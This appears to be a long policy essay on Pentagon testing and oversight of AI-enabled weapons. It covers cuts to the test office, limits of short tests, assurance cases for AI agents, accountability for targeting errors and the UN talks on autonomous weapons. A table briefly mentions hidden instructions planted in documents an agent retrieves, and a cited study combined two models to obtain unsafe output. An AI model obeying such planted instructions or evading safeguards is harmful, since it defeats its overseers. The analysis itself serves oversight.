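On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there. He gave contracting officers seven days to end all contractor support and barred the office from asking for any of it back for 60 days. He estimated that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

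Sources disagree about how large the office was beforehand, mostly because they count different things. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people, 82 civilian and 12 military. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reported 118 civilians. GAO later found 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The gap between 82 and 106 may come from different counting dates, or from civilians on loan from the armed services, whom Hegseth sent back.

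The order cut the office by about half, from 94 to 45, including military staff, or by about three-quarters, from 126 to 30, counting only authorised civilian posts. By September 2025 the civilian posts had risen to 45.

Salaries can explain only a small part of the claimed saving of $300 million, from an office whose whole budget was about $377 million. Even at $250,000 a year each, the 96 lost posts would account for only $24 million. The rest probably came mostly from contractors. The claim that the cuts removed only duplicate work therefore depends largely on whether the contractors' work was duplicate, and some of it plainly wasn't. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that supplied technical analysis, also kept the office's central store of test data, and staff lost access to the data for about two months.

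The best defence of the staff cut is that the armed services run the tests and write the first evaluation, so the office provides only a second opinion. A former senior defence official made this argument in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, and thought the cut was unlikely to make equipment less safe and a change in testing standards would be more worrying. Other former officials thought the cut might speed up fielding but would weaken independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Robert Behler, who led the office during Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law requires, which includes an annual report that ran to 498 pages for 2024.

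The former official's confidence depends on service testers standing up to the people who want the weapon. In 1997, some service testers told GAO that it was easier to take unpopular positions when the test office backed them, and a smaller office can back fewer testers. The official also spoke seven months before Hegseth's AI strategy listed testing among the "blockers" to eliminate. That strategy makes a change in standards easier to imagine.

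Some people doubt that efficiency was the only motive. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cited unnamed sources who said the office's plans to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile defence system had helped to trigger the order. Members of both parties in Congress raised concerns. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the cuts would amount to "a reversal of congressional policy". Congress has since required the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties.

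### The June 2026 audit

A Senate committee asked GAO to examine the results. GAO's auditors carried out the work for *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) from January to June 2026. They compared staffing records from before and after the order, interviewed officials in the test office and elsewhere in the Pentagon, and reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses. They did not test any weapons themselves.

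The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Programmes came off the list because their testing was complete, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, or the office decided they no longer needed oversight. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026) counted 152 programmes on the shorter list, perhaps because it counted on a different date or used only the public version.

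Even with fewer programmes on the office's list, each person had more to do. The office went from about two programmes per authorised civilian post to almost six, then down to about four as posts returned. The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. They said these changes made weapons more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls".

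The auditors identified a risk but confirmed no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops this way. Their witnesses had just lost many colleagues, which may have influenced their views. But an office with too few experts will find fewer faults, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that the weapons are sound.

The most important finding for AI is that the test office oversees few middle-tier programmes. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them, but by February 2026 it was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Test office staff feared that the services could choose the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The low number does not show that any service has done so, because a programme manager may choose this route simply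 to save time. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require some oversight of these programmes.

More staff alone would not make the office good at testing AI. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. Independent testing can also begin before the end of development. In a separate audit in December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier and test in repeated rounds. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the audit's 13 recommendations but had not addressed any of them by August 2026, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

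The public can now see less of what the office finds. On 30 July 2026, it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. An official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses (Defense News, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). That is a reasonable worry about future reports but a weaker reason to hide old ones, which foreign governments have had years to copy. The law also requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of its reports.

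### More waivers and fewer people to judge them

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, argued in 2026 that the Pentagon was expanding the power to waive checks while losing the people able to use that power well. In her view, the January strategy makes oversight a negotiable exception rather than a baseline. Retirements, buyouts and layoffs were shrinking the acquisition workforce. An official needs to know what a skipped test might have found and how much harm the fault could do to make a sensible decision about a waiver, and the people who know this are often the most experienced.

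Tillipman also noted that the strategy does not mention compensating controls (substitute safeguards) for waivers, according to WashingtonExec (2026). For example, if the Barrier Removal Board postponed a test of targeting software, it could restrict the software to training exercises until the test took place.

Her premise about the workforce is at least broadly right. Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly 10% of the total, and did not assess the effects. That figure covers all civilian jobs, so it does not show how many buyers and testers left.

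The Pentagon's best reply is that a smaller workforce needs fewer rules. If officials spend their time on duplicate paperwork, waiving it gives them more time for hard cases. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* also promises to "elevate and empower" the acquisition workforce. In *Last Supper Over*, Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon, blames delay on thousands of "invisible non-statutory rules". Hegseth openly acknowledged the tradeoff in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

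This reply is convincing for duplicate forms but less so for tests, because someone has to decide which requirements are useful. Attaching a condition and an end date to each waiver would address much of Tillipman's objection without adding much delay.

### How much a short test can prove

Suppose the Army tests a hypothetical AI system called Tally on 300 buildings, and it never mistakes a protected building for a military one. Its true failure rate could still be serious.

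If the program fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the 95% upper bound, which is roughly the highest failure rate that the test has not ruled out:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. A program that fails 1% of the time would still get through 300 trials without a failure about once in 20 attempts. If it were used 1,000 times a day, it would fail about ten of those times.

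| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate, with 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | about 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 1 every 10 days |

The bound is a worst case, and Tally's true failure rate might be close to zero. But a single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are statistically independent, so that one failure does not make another more likely. Three hundred video frames of the same clinic are closer to one trial than to 300. It assumes, too, that the failure rate stays the same and that the trials resemble real use. An enemy who learns to disguise command posts can quickly raise the rate. A software update can also raise it, so strictly speaking the count returns to zero with each new version unless someone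 shows that the change does not matter. Under the strategy's 30-day target for new models, 3,000 fresh trials would mean 100 a day.

Finally, somebody has to recognise and count every failure, and an independent office can help. During tests of Joint STARS, a radar aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground, hills sometimes blocked the radar's view. The Air Force wanted to record "nothing significant to report" when this happened, but the test office objected because the radar could not see anything.

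In developmental testing, engineers can run thousands of stored images through a program in a night. Trials with real troops and a mock enemy are much more expensive. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) reports that even for conventional weapons, testers fairly regularly lack the resources to examine every critical question. People who want faster fielding can fairly argue that no affordable exercise would prove Tally safe, whereas troops who used it 1,000 times a day would complete 3,000 trials in three days. But if the failure rate were 1%, about 30 of those trials would be failures.

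## The case for testing that continues after fielding

An army can learn most of what it needs to know about an artillery shell from one thorough test before fielding, because the shell will be much the same in ten years. It learns much less from testing a targeting program once if the vendor replaces the model several times a year, or if the program changes between updates because it remembers earlier work. Several specialists therefore want the Pentagon to test AI before fielding and keep testing it for as long as troops use it. They tend to agree with Hegseth that the old process was too slow, and with his critics that the Pentagon has too few people who can tell whether a system works. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, urged the Pentagon in August 2026 to accept more operational risk but modernise testing and oversight rather than eliminate them.

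### Removing barriers and building capacity

Kane and Chaudhry made a fuller version of this argument the same month. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for stricter limits on AI, yet he and Kane thought the barriers Hegseth removed were "long overdue for removal". They object that waiving a rule can't give the Pentagon the engineers, computers and test data it needs to find out whether a new model works.

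Kane and Chaudhry separate the authority to operate, which covers only network security, from capability evaluation, which tests whether the software does what the vendor says, under what conditions, and how it fails. They would speed up the security check by giving frequently updated models provisional approval and then monitoring them. They would not relax the capability evaluation, and would keep a model out of targeting work until tests against human analysts had shown it to be accurate.

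In their view, the Pentagon cannot do such evaluations at the scale it needs and relies on vendors' benchmarks instead. The latest public comparison between human analysts and Maven, the targeting system that Central Command used against Iran, dates from 2024. In evaluations by the XVIII Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for the analysts. No public test shows whether that gap had changed by the Iran campaign two years later.

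Money alone would not fix this quickly. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a new engineer waits most of a year for a security clearance, and accrediting a Pentagon computing facility takes six to 18 months, or more than two years if it handles classified work. Contracts often don't give the Pentagon the right to train AI on data from its own operations. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors approved for its most secret networks from one to eight, and all their models need to be evaluated.

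Kane and Chaudhry also criticise NSPM-11, the June White House memorandum, for requiring assurance without naming an office to provide it or funding the work. This is mostly fair. The White House told Hegseth, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, as well as the standard testing methods, but the memorandum does not assign anyone to run the tests. Kane and Chaudhry also say that it requires the military to deploy new models within a month, but that deadline comes from Hegseth's January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's public text.

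The memorandum also replaced an earlier presidential order and dropped that order's layered pre-deployment reviews, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Officials have to learn from a system's use whatever they did not learn before fielding it.

The test office and the Responsible AI office could take on the work, but the test office has lost much of its staff. The Responsible AI office began to build clearer testing processes in spring 2026, Kane and Chaudhry write, but then lost people to a buyout programme and an order to return to in-person work. According to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February, when most of the oversight office's posts were empty.

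Congress ordered some of the missing capacity in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, including a protected environment for testing AI, a cross-service team to assess models, and a committee to settle who oversees what. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon had set up none of these by August, although all three deadlines had passed. They want Hegseth to make evaluation capacity a pace-setting project, and Congress to pay for independent test centres at universities and federally funded research institutes. The centres would repeat their tests on every new version of a model.

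### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

Repeated tests are useful only if somebody can say what each result supports. The usual tool is an assurance case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide it into three parts, which the hypothetical Tally program can illustrate:

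- The claim is what must be true for the Army to accept the system. For example, Tally mistakes a protected building for a military one less than 1% of the time when trained officers use it over towns.
- The evidence is what testers observed, such as 300 protected buildings without a mistake.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. It might say that the 300 buildings resemble those in the war zone, that the mock enemy used realistic disguises, and that troops will use the same software that the testers tried.

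If the vendor now replaces Tally's model, the claim is unchanged and the test report is still accurate, but the argument fails because troops no longer use the software that was tested. An official who looks only for a claim and a test report will find both in the file and may not notice the problem. Richard and colleagues consider this the main danger.

An assurance case depends on the standard of evidence behind it, and the armed services don't share a standard. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, gives the example of a program that predicts faults in Air Force jet engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would not even have to read the Air Force's assurance case. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant who specialises in engineering, objects that each service sets its own rules on sample sizes, statistical methods and tests against an enemy, so one service's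 results have no formal weight in another, though he accepts different tests for different uses.

### Eight assumptions that AI agents weaken

Assurance is even harder for AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by choosing their own steps, using other software and keeping a memory. When the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which uses agents to prepare options for commanders, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". To learn whether existing methods could provide such testing and oversight, Richard and colleagues took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

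| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort the system's behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | It makes up its own sequences of steps, so similar requests can lead to very different actions |
| Specifiable inputs | They know in advance what kinds of information the system will receive | It chooses its own sources as it works, and a document it retrieves may contain hidden instructions |
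| Fixed connections | They know which tools, databases and platforms the system will use | It may gain new tools or subordinate agents after fielding |
| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step depends on the last, so a small early difference can change the outcome |
| Current evidence | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory can change its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
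| Stable objective | The goal stays fixed during testing and use | It breaks a goal into smaller ones and reorders them as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts help to predict how the whole will behave | Agents pass each other free-form text, and answers that are sound separately may conflict when combined |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system well enough, and has the time and authority, to stop it | It acts quickly and opaquely, and approval can become routine |

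One example of why bounded behaviour matters is an agent that reassigns military units. The agent could propose moving a maintenance unit between two support areas, or it could propose moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Under a conventional test plan, testers could count both as "unit reassignment" and try only one.

Testing whether an agent's objective is stable is difficult for a different reason. An agent that changes its priorities may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and its output can look the same either way.

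Tests of separate parts can mislead, because two AI models that pass separately can fail as a pair. The paper cites a 2024 study by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve a military system or a team of agents working together.

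Most of the paper's case rests on reasoning from documents, along with about a dozen interviews, and the research did not include testing any agents. The paper concludes that published methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for use in a headquarters", but it does not show that any fielded agent is unsafe. Classified programmes may also have better methods than the published ones.

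The paper argues that narrower claims are still possible. Testers could approve an agent for one role, judge the steps it takes as well as its final answer, and measure how much its behaviour varies between identical runs. Separate software could block certain actions unless a person had authorised them. For agents that change through memory, the paper suggests keeping a frozen copy of the version that passed its tests. Testers would periodically give the copy a sample of real inputs and compare its answers with those of the agent in use. Where no method can settle a doubt, the approval should have an expiry condition and a named owner. The paper does not assess ways to make agents easier to supervise, though many military assurances about AI depend on a human supervisor.

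### What a model update does to earlier results

Suppose Tally still only ranks targets for an officer, and its vendor replaces the model but not the cameras, screens or network connections. The Army can keep some of its existing evidence, but not all of it. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the evidence, and who might decide in a well-run programme.

| Evidence from the old version | After the update | Who decides |
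|---|---|---|
| Cameras and radio receivers work in rain and dust | Carries over, because the equipment is the same | Programme manager |
| The network keeps intruders out | Mostly carries over, but the new model files need a scan and fresh attempts to trick the model | Authorising official |
| No mistakes on 300 protected buildings | Testers must rerun it, partly with new images | Army test agency |
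| Tally recognises disguised command posts | Testers must rerun it against a mock enemy | Army test agency |
| Officers notice when a ranking is wrong | Partly carries over, but a short trial is needed if the new model makes different kinds of mistake | Army test agency |
| Troops can use Tally lawfully | Carries over if the use is unchanged and the new error rates stay within what the lawyer assumed | Army lawyer |

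Testers need to rerun the tests even when an update raises Tally's score. Suppose the old version identified 800 of 1,000 stored images correctly and the new one identifies 850. The new version might have corrected 110 old mistakes and made 60 new ones. If even five of those 60 are clinics that it now labels as command posts, the update has made Tally more accurate on average but more dangerous to patients. Testers need to compare the two versions image by image to find such errors.

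Testing a new model on stored images takes little effort, but the vendor may have trained the model on some of them. According to Courtney, a 2024 manual from the test office requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Somebody therefore has to keep collecting new images and withhold them from the vendor.

It may be unclear who decides whether to retest Tally. If the Army treats Tally as part of a weapon, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the Army to retest it after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. If Tally is ordinary software, the rules are weaker. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced a made-up AI programme and a conventional software programme through the planning documents of the Pentagon's software pathway. They found weak or absent direction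 on when to retrain a model, what to do when its performance drifts, and how to trace its origins. Other guidance fills some of these gaps, but each programme office has to find and interpret it.

Without a clear rule, the vendor could end up making the decision by releasing an update. NSPM-11 offers some protection by directing agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An official who must approve an update can ask for a test first, though the clause doesn't require it.

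Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from medical device regulation, in which the maker and the regulator agree in advance which changes are allowed and under what conditions. For Tally, the Army might accept any update that passes the stored-image tests with no new mistakes on protected buildings, and require a full trial for every other update.

Some monitoring after fielding is already compulsory on paper, as Courtney notes, because the same test office manual requires programme managers to "detect, track, and respond to deviations in performance". But this is a Pentagon rule, so the Barrier Removal Board can probably waive it. Hegseth's monthly progress reports also concentrate on new systems. Courtney would add automatic monitoring for every AI programme, a yearly update to each assurance case, and quarterly joint reviews of the lead projects.

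Congress may also ask for more information about models in use. In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a proposal that would order the Secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

### Who bears the risk of a test in use

People who want stricter testing object that continuing to test after fielding makes troops and civilians the test subjects. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, must meet the same established risk thresholds as other safety-critical defence systems. It warns that current evaluation methods are heading for a race to the bottom. A promise to monitor a system closely after fielding could easily become an excuse to field it before it meets those thresholds.

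Monitoring can also take a long time to reveal a problem. Suppose an update raises Tally's failure rate from 1% to 2%, and the Army checks 100 of its 1,000 daily results. After ten days the Army has checked 1,000 results, in which it would expect about 10 failures at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If it treats 16 or more failures as an alarm, it has about a five-in-six chance of detecting the change by then, and would get a false alarm about one time in 20 if the rate had not changed. In those ten days Tally will have made about 200 mistakes, twice as many as the old version would have.

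Even this assumes that the checkers know the right answer. They do in an exercise, because the Army placed the targets itself, but in a war even video of the strike may not show what the target was.

Advocates of continuous testing reply that they would keep the test before fielding. Kane and Chaudhry would make capability evaluation a condition of entry, and Courtney would require a full assurance case for targeting software. The Army could also run an update in the background for a few weeks while officers saw only the old version's rankings, so that the update's early mistakes would not affect any strike. This trial would not show how officers respond to the new version or how an enemy adapts to it.

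Their better reply is that the risk exists whether or not anybody measures it. If the Army fields Tally after one test and never checks it again, the same update causes the same 200 mistakes, and nobody reports them. This is a good reason to monitor every fielded system, but it doesn't justify fielding one before the initial test is complete.

### Whether continuous testing would be any faster

Supporters of rapid fielding can object that continuous testing delays every new version for review, not just the first. If a vendor releases a model every 90 days and each evaluation takes 30 days, troops spend a third of the time without the newest version. If each evaluation takes 120 days and the same team does them all, the Army has to skip some releases.

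Courtney proposes matching the level of testing to the level of risk. A joint board would certify low-risk tools such as office chatbots within 72 hours, mostly by automated checks. For programs that support a mission, such as intelligence aids, a service would have 15 days to review a model that another service had already certified. Autonomous weapons and targeting software would go through the full assurance case.

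Courtney concedes that the board could become a bottleneck. To prevent this, he proposes strict time limits, automatic approval for the lowest tier, and a clause that would return the board's powers to the services if the board missed its own deadlines during its first 18 months. The deadlines would pressure the board to approve systems it had doubts about, though this matters much less for a chatbot than for a weapon. Courtney acknowledges that he does not estimate the plan's cost.

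Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing would speed up adoption, because commanders avoid tools they don't trust. This may be true in combat units, but Kane and Chaudhry offer little evidence for it. The rapid growth of GenAI.mil suggests that office staff, at least, do not wait for independent evaluations.

The plan would save the most time on office software, where few people object to speed. Courtney sets no time limit for the full assurance case, so targeting programs could still wait for months while newer models came out.

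## The case that the chain of command already answers

However well the Army tests Tally, the program will sometimes pick the wrong building, and somebody has to answer for the result. The US government and many military lawyers think the law already settles who that is. They see a weapon as a tool, even if software chooses its targets. The people who order and carry out an attack answer for it, and the state answers for its armed forces. On this view, software that picks the wrong target no more requires a new law of war than a faulty fuse that causes a shell to hit a school.

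The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* states that, when autonomous weapons are used, the duties to spare civilians and avoid excessive harm bind people, not the weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate care" from anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's AI principles, which cover earlier stages too and keep personnel responsible for the "development, deployment, and use" of AI.

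Supporters of this view reasonably argue that if the law treated AI as a new kind of actor, commanders could blame it for their own carelessness and would have less reason to be careful. They can also point out that every war already includes deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible, because troops make honest mistakes and the law does not treat a reasonable mistake as a crime. Critics who think AI creates a "responsibility gap", a harm that nobody can fairly answer for, therefore have to show that AI makes such cases more common or harder to excuse.

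### What the law requires

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind, called the mental element. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, normally requires "intent and knowledge". An officer who shells a clinic, sincerely believing it is a command post, does not intend to attack patients, so he lacks the mental element even if he was careless. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required less for attacks on civilians. It accepted recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway, but not negligence, which means missing a risk that a careful person would have seen. The United States is not a party to the Rome Statute and tries its own troops under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which includes lesser offences, such as dereliction of duty and negligent homicide, for which negligence can be enough.

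Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for the crimes of subordinates. A prosecutor has to prove that she had effective control over them, that she knew or should have known they were committing a crime or about to commit one, and that she failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it or have them punished. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard can cover a commander who never looked for information she ought to have had, while Additional Protocol I requires that she already had information that should have led her to conclude that a crime was under way or about to happen. For civilian superiors, the Rome Statute requires actual knowledge or conscious disregard of clear warnings.

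Under either treaty, the doctrine applies only if a human subordinate has committed a crime. Tally can't commit a crime, and a malfunction isn't one. Judges developed the doctrine for commanders who let their troops murder and loot, and it fits badly when everyone below the commander acted in good faith.

A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, whether or not any individual is guilty. A Hague Convention of 1907, to which the United States is a party, makes a warring state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", including acts that its orders forbade. But there may be no breach if the troops did everything feasible to check the target. The families of the dead usually cannot bring such a claim themselves, because one government must bring it against another, and an international court can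 hear it only if both governments have consented.

### What NSPM-11 adds

President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, appears to make the chain of command central to American policy on military AI. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, calls accountability a "central pillar" and traces a chain of command from the American people through the President to the warfighter.

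The memorandum's paragraph on accountability is much narrower. The White House bars national security agencies from using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting "these obligations", which concern the rights of Americans. The paragraph does not mention weapons that fail. A separate paragraph requires AI to be reliable and controllable, but it does not name anyone who must answer if it is not. The public text defines "AI incident response", which covers recovery from technical malfunctions, but does not use the term anywhere else. A classified annex due in September may cover more.

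The memorandum sets strict rules for one kind of waiver. An agency may keep a contract with a company that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, but only for a fixed period of up to a year. The agency's head must report the exception in writing to two of the President's assistants within 30 days. There is no comparable rule for waiving a safety review.

Nguyen and Horowitz assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it sensibly places accountability where authority already lies. But he thinks it leaves unresolved whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what AI may lawfully do, and he wants Congress to write the accountability mechanisms into law. Horowitz, a former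 Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry the policy out. He argues that accountability within the executive branch works only if the people enforcing it respect outside checks.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that the White House dropped an earlier framework that banned some uses of AI and set minimum risk practices for others. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is mainly about privacy, but the criticism also applies to weapons, because it is hard to show that an official fell short when there is no minimum standard.

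### A commander who does not know about the waiver

Suppose the Army treats Tally as part of an artillery system, so that Directive 3000.09 requires an operational test. The Barrier Removal Board waives the test, and nobody tells the brigade commander about the waiver when she receives the software. Her targeting officer then shells a clinic that Tally has ranked as a command post. The test would probably have revealed the fault.

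Tally arrived with a manual, a training course and an authority to operate, and the commander may not have realised that the authority to operate covers only network security. Commanders generally assume that their equipment has passed its checks, because it would be hard to fight otherwise. Hegseth's strategy is public, so she could have known that the Pentagon waives some tests, but not that it had waived this one. She could have asked, or tried Tally on known buildings before using it in battle. Armies also keep lists of hospitals and other protected sites, and an investigator would want to know whether her staff checked theirs.

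The table shows how the legal tests would probably apply.

| Who | If nobody tells the commander | If she gets a specific warning |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting officer | Honest mistake, so no war crime; possible dereliction if he skipped a required check | The same, unless she passes the warning on and he ignores it |
| Commander | No crime by a subordinate, so no command responsibility; possible discipline for careless procedures | Must take feasible precautions; doing nothing could be negligent or even reckless |
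| Officer who knew of the waiver | Possible dereliction, if he had a duty to pass it on | Has met that duty |
| Board members | No control over the unit and no knowledge of a crime | The same, and they can point to the warning |
| United States | Responsible if the strike broke the law of war | The same, but with a weaker defence if she took no precautions |

Command responsibility fails here mainly because the targeting officer made an honest mistake. He committed no crime for his commander to answer for, so it doesn't matter what she should have known.

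The board is even further from meeting the legal tests. The operational chain of command runs from the President through the Secretary to the regional commander and down to her brigade. The board belongs to the separate chain that buys and tests equipment, and the two chains meet only at the Secretary, so the board's members had no control over her troops. They were not accomplices either, because an accomplice has to know about the crime. If they had known that Tally often confused clinics with command posts and concealed it, a prosecutor could argue that they were reckless. A routine waiver within their powers gives a prosecutor almost no basis for a case. The Secretary oversees both chains, but ordering faster fielding is very different from knowing that troops are about to commit a crime.

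The state is in a different position because the board and the gun crew are both part of the US government. The government could not easily claim that it did everything feasible to spare the clinic when its own board had cancelled the test. Its lawyers might reply that the duty to take precautions falls on the people who plan or decide on an attack, and that those people did their best with what they knew. It is uncertain which argument would win.

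Defenders of the present system can also point out that the Army holds commanders responsible for everything their units do or fail to do, and can remove a commander it no longer trusts without proving an offence. Someone would then answer for the clinic, but removing the commander would not penalize the people who skipped the test and would give them little reason to handle the next waiver differently.

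Telling her about the waiver makes the strike less likely but shifts more of the responsibility onto her. If she learns that nobody has tested Tally on protected buildings, she can demand a second source for every building or use Tally only in open country. If she does neither, negligence becomes much easier to prove. A line on page 90 of the manual that reads "operational test waived" would expose her to blame without helping her see what to guard against. The first strike also gives her reason to doubt Tally, so she can't claim otherwise if it picks out a second clinic a week later.

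### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. By December 2025, their group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems had provisionally agreed on a section about accountability. Under the group's *Rolling text* (2025), states and individuals remain responsible because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States should consider this responsibility across a weapon's life cycle, which could extend it to the officials who buy and test the weapon. They must use such weapons within a responsible human chain of command and have effective ways to investigate possible violations. They should train personnel in what the weapons can and can't do. The draft does not define what a commander ought to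 have known.

This differs from the American view mainly on what makes accountability possible. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, told the experts in March that accountability requires "meaningful human control over weapons systems". The American view is that people answer for an attack because of their place in the chain of command. The uninformed commander is a difficult case for that view because she was in the chain of command but lacked the information.

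The text became weaker in the last week of talks. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented a revised draft on 3 September, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He changed two paragraphs, apparently those on preventing and investigating violations, to allow for states having different obligations. He also softened a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon, so that states would only have to ensure that it "can be understood". A state might satisfy the new wording with a test record that the commander never saw.

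American and Russian diplomats then led a rewrite in the final 15 hours, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), which relays a Washington Post report based partly on anonymous sources. The rewrite removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked governments to keep both requirements in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The deletion also matters for accountability, because a prosecutor will struggle to prove that a commander foresaw the harm if nobody can predict what a weapon will do.

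The experts' report, adopted by consensus on 4 September, defines an autonomous weapon by what the system can do "without intervention by a human being operating the system". As under the American directive, Tally would count as autonomous only once the Army let it direct drones. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that a literal reading could also cover equipment that only helps such a weapon find targets. That equipment might then need a legal weapons review under Article 36.

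Both sides accept that the law of war binds people and states rather than machines. Russia and the United States conclude that existing law is enough, while others think it leaves gaps in accountability that new rules should close, as ThePrint reported in March. Governments set out their positions at a preparatory meeting in September, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*:

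- Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.
- The United States wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, along with voluntary exchanges about national practice.
- China supported developing rules by consensus, India wanted more deliberation, and Britain wanted a mandate with broad support.
- France was open to negotiations and listed the practical implementation of accountability among the subjects that needed more work.
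- Austria and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate, and Switzerland favoured a legally binding instrument.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found the experts' report incomplete but sufficient to start negotiations. By the middle of the November review conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but this majority was not enough under the consensus rule.

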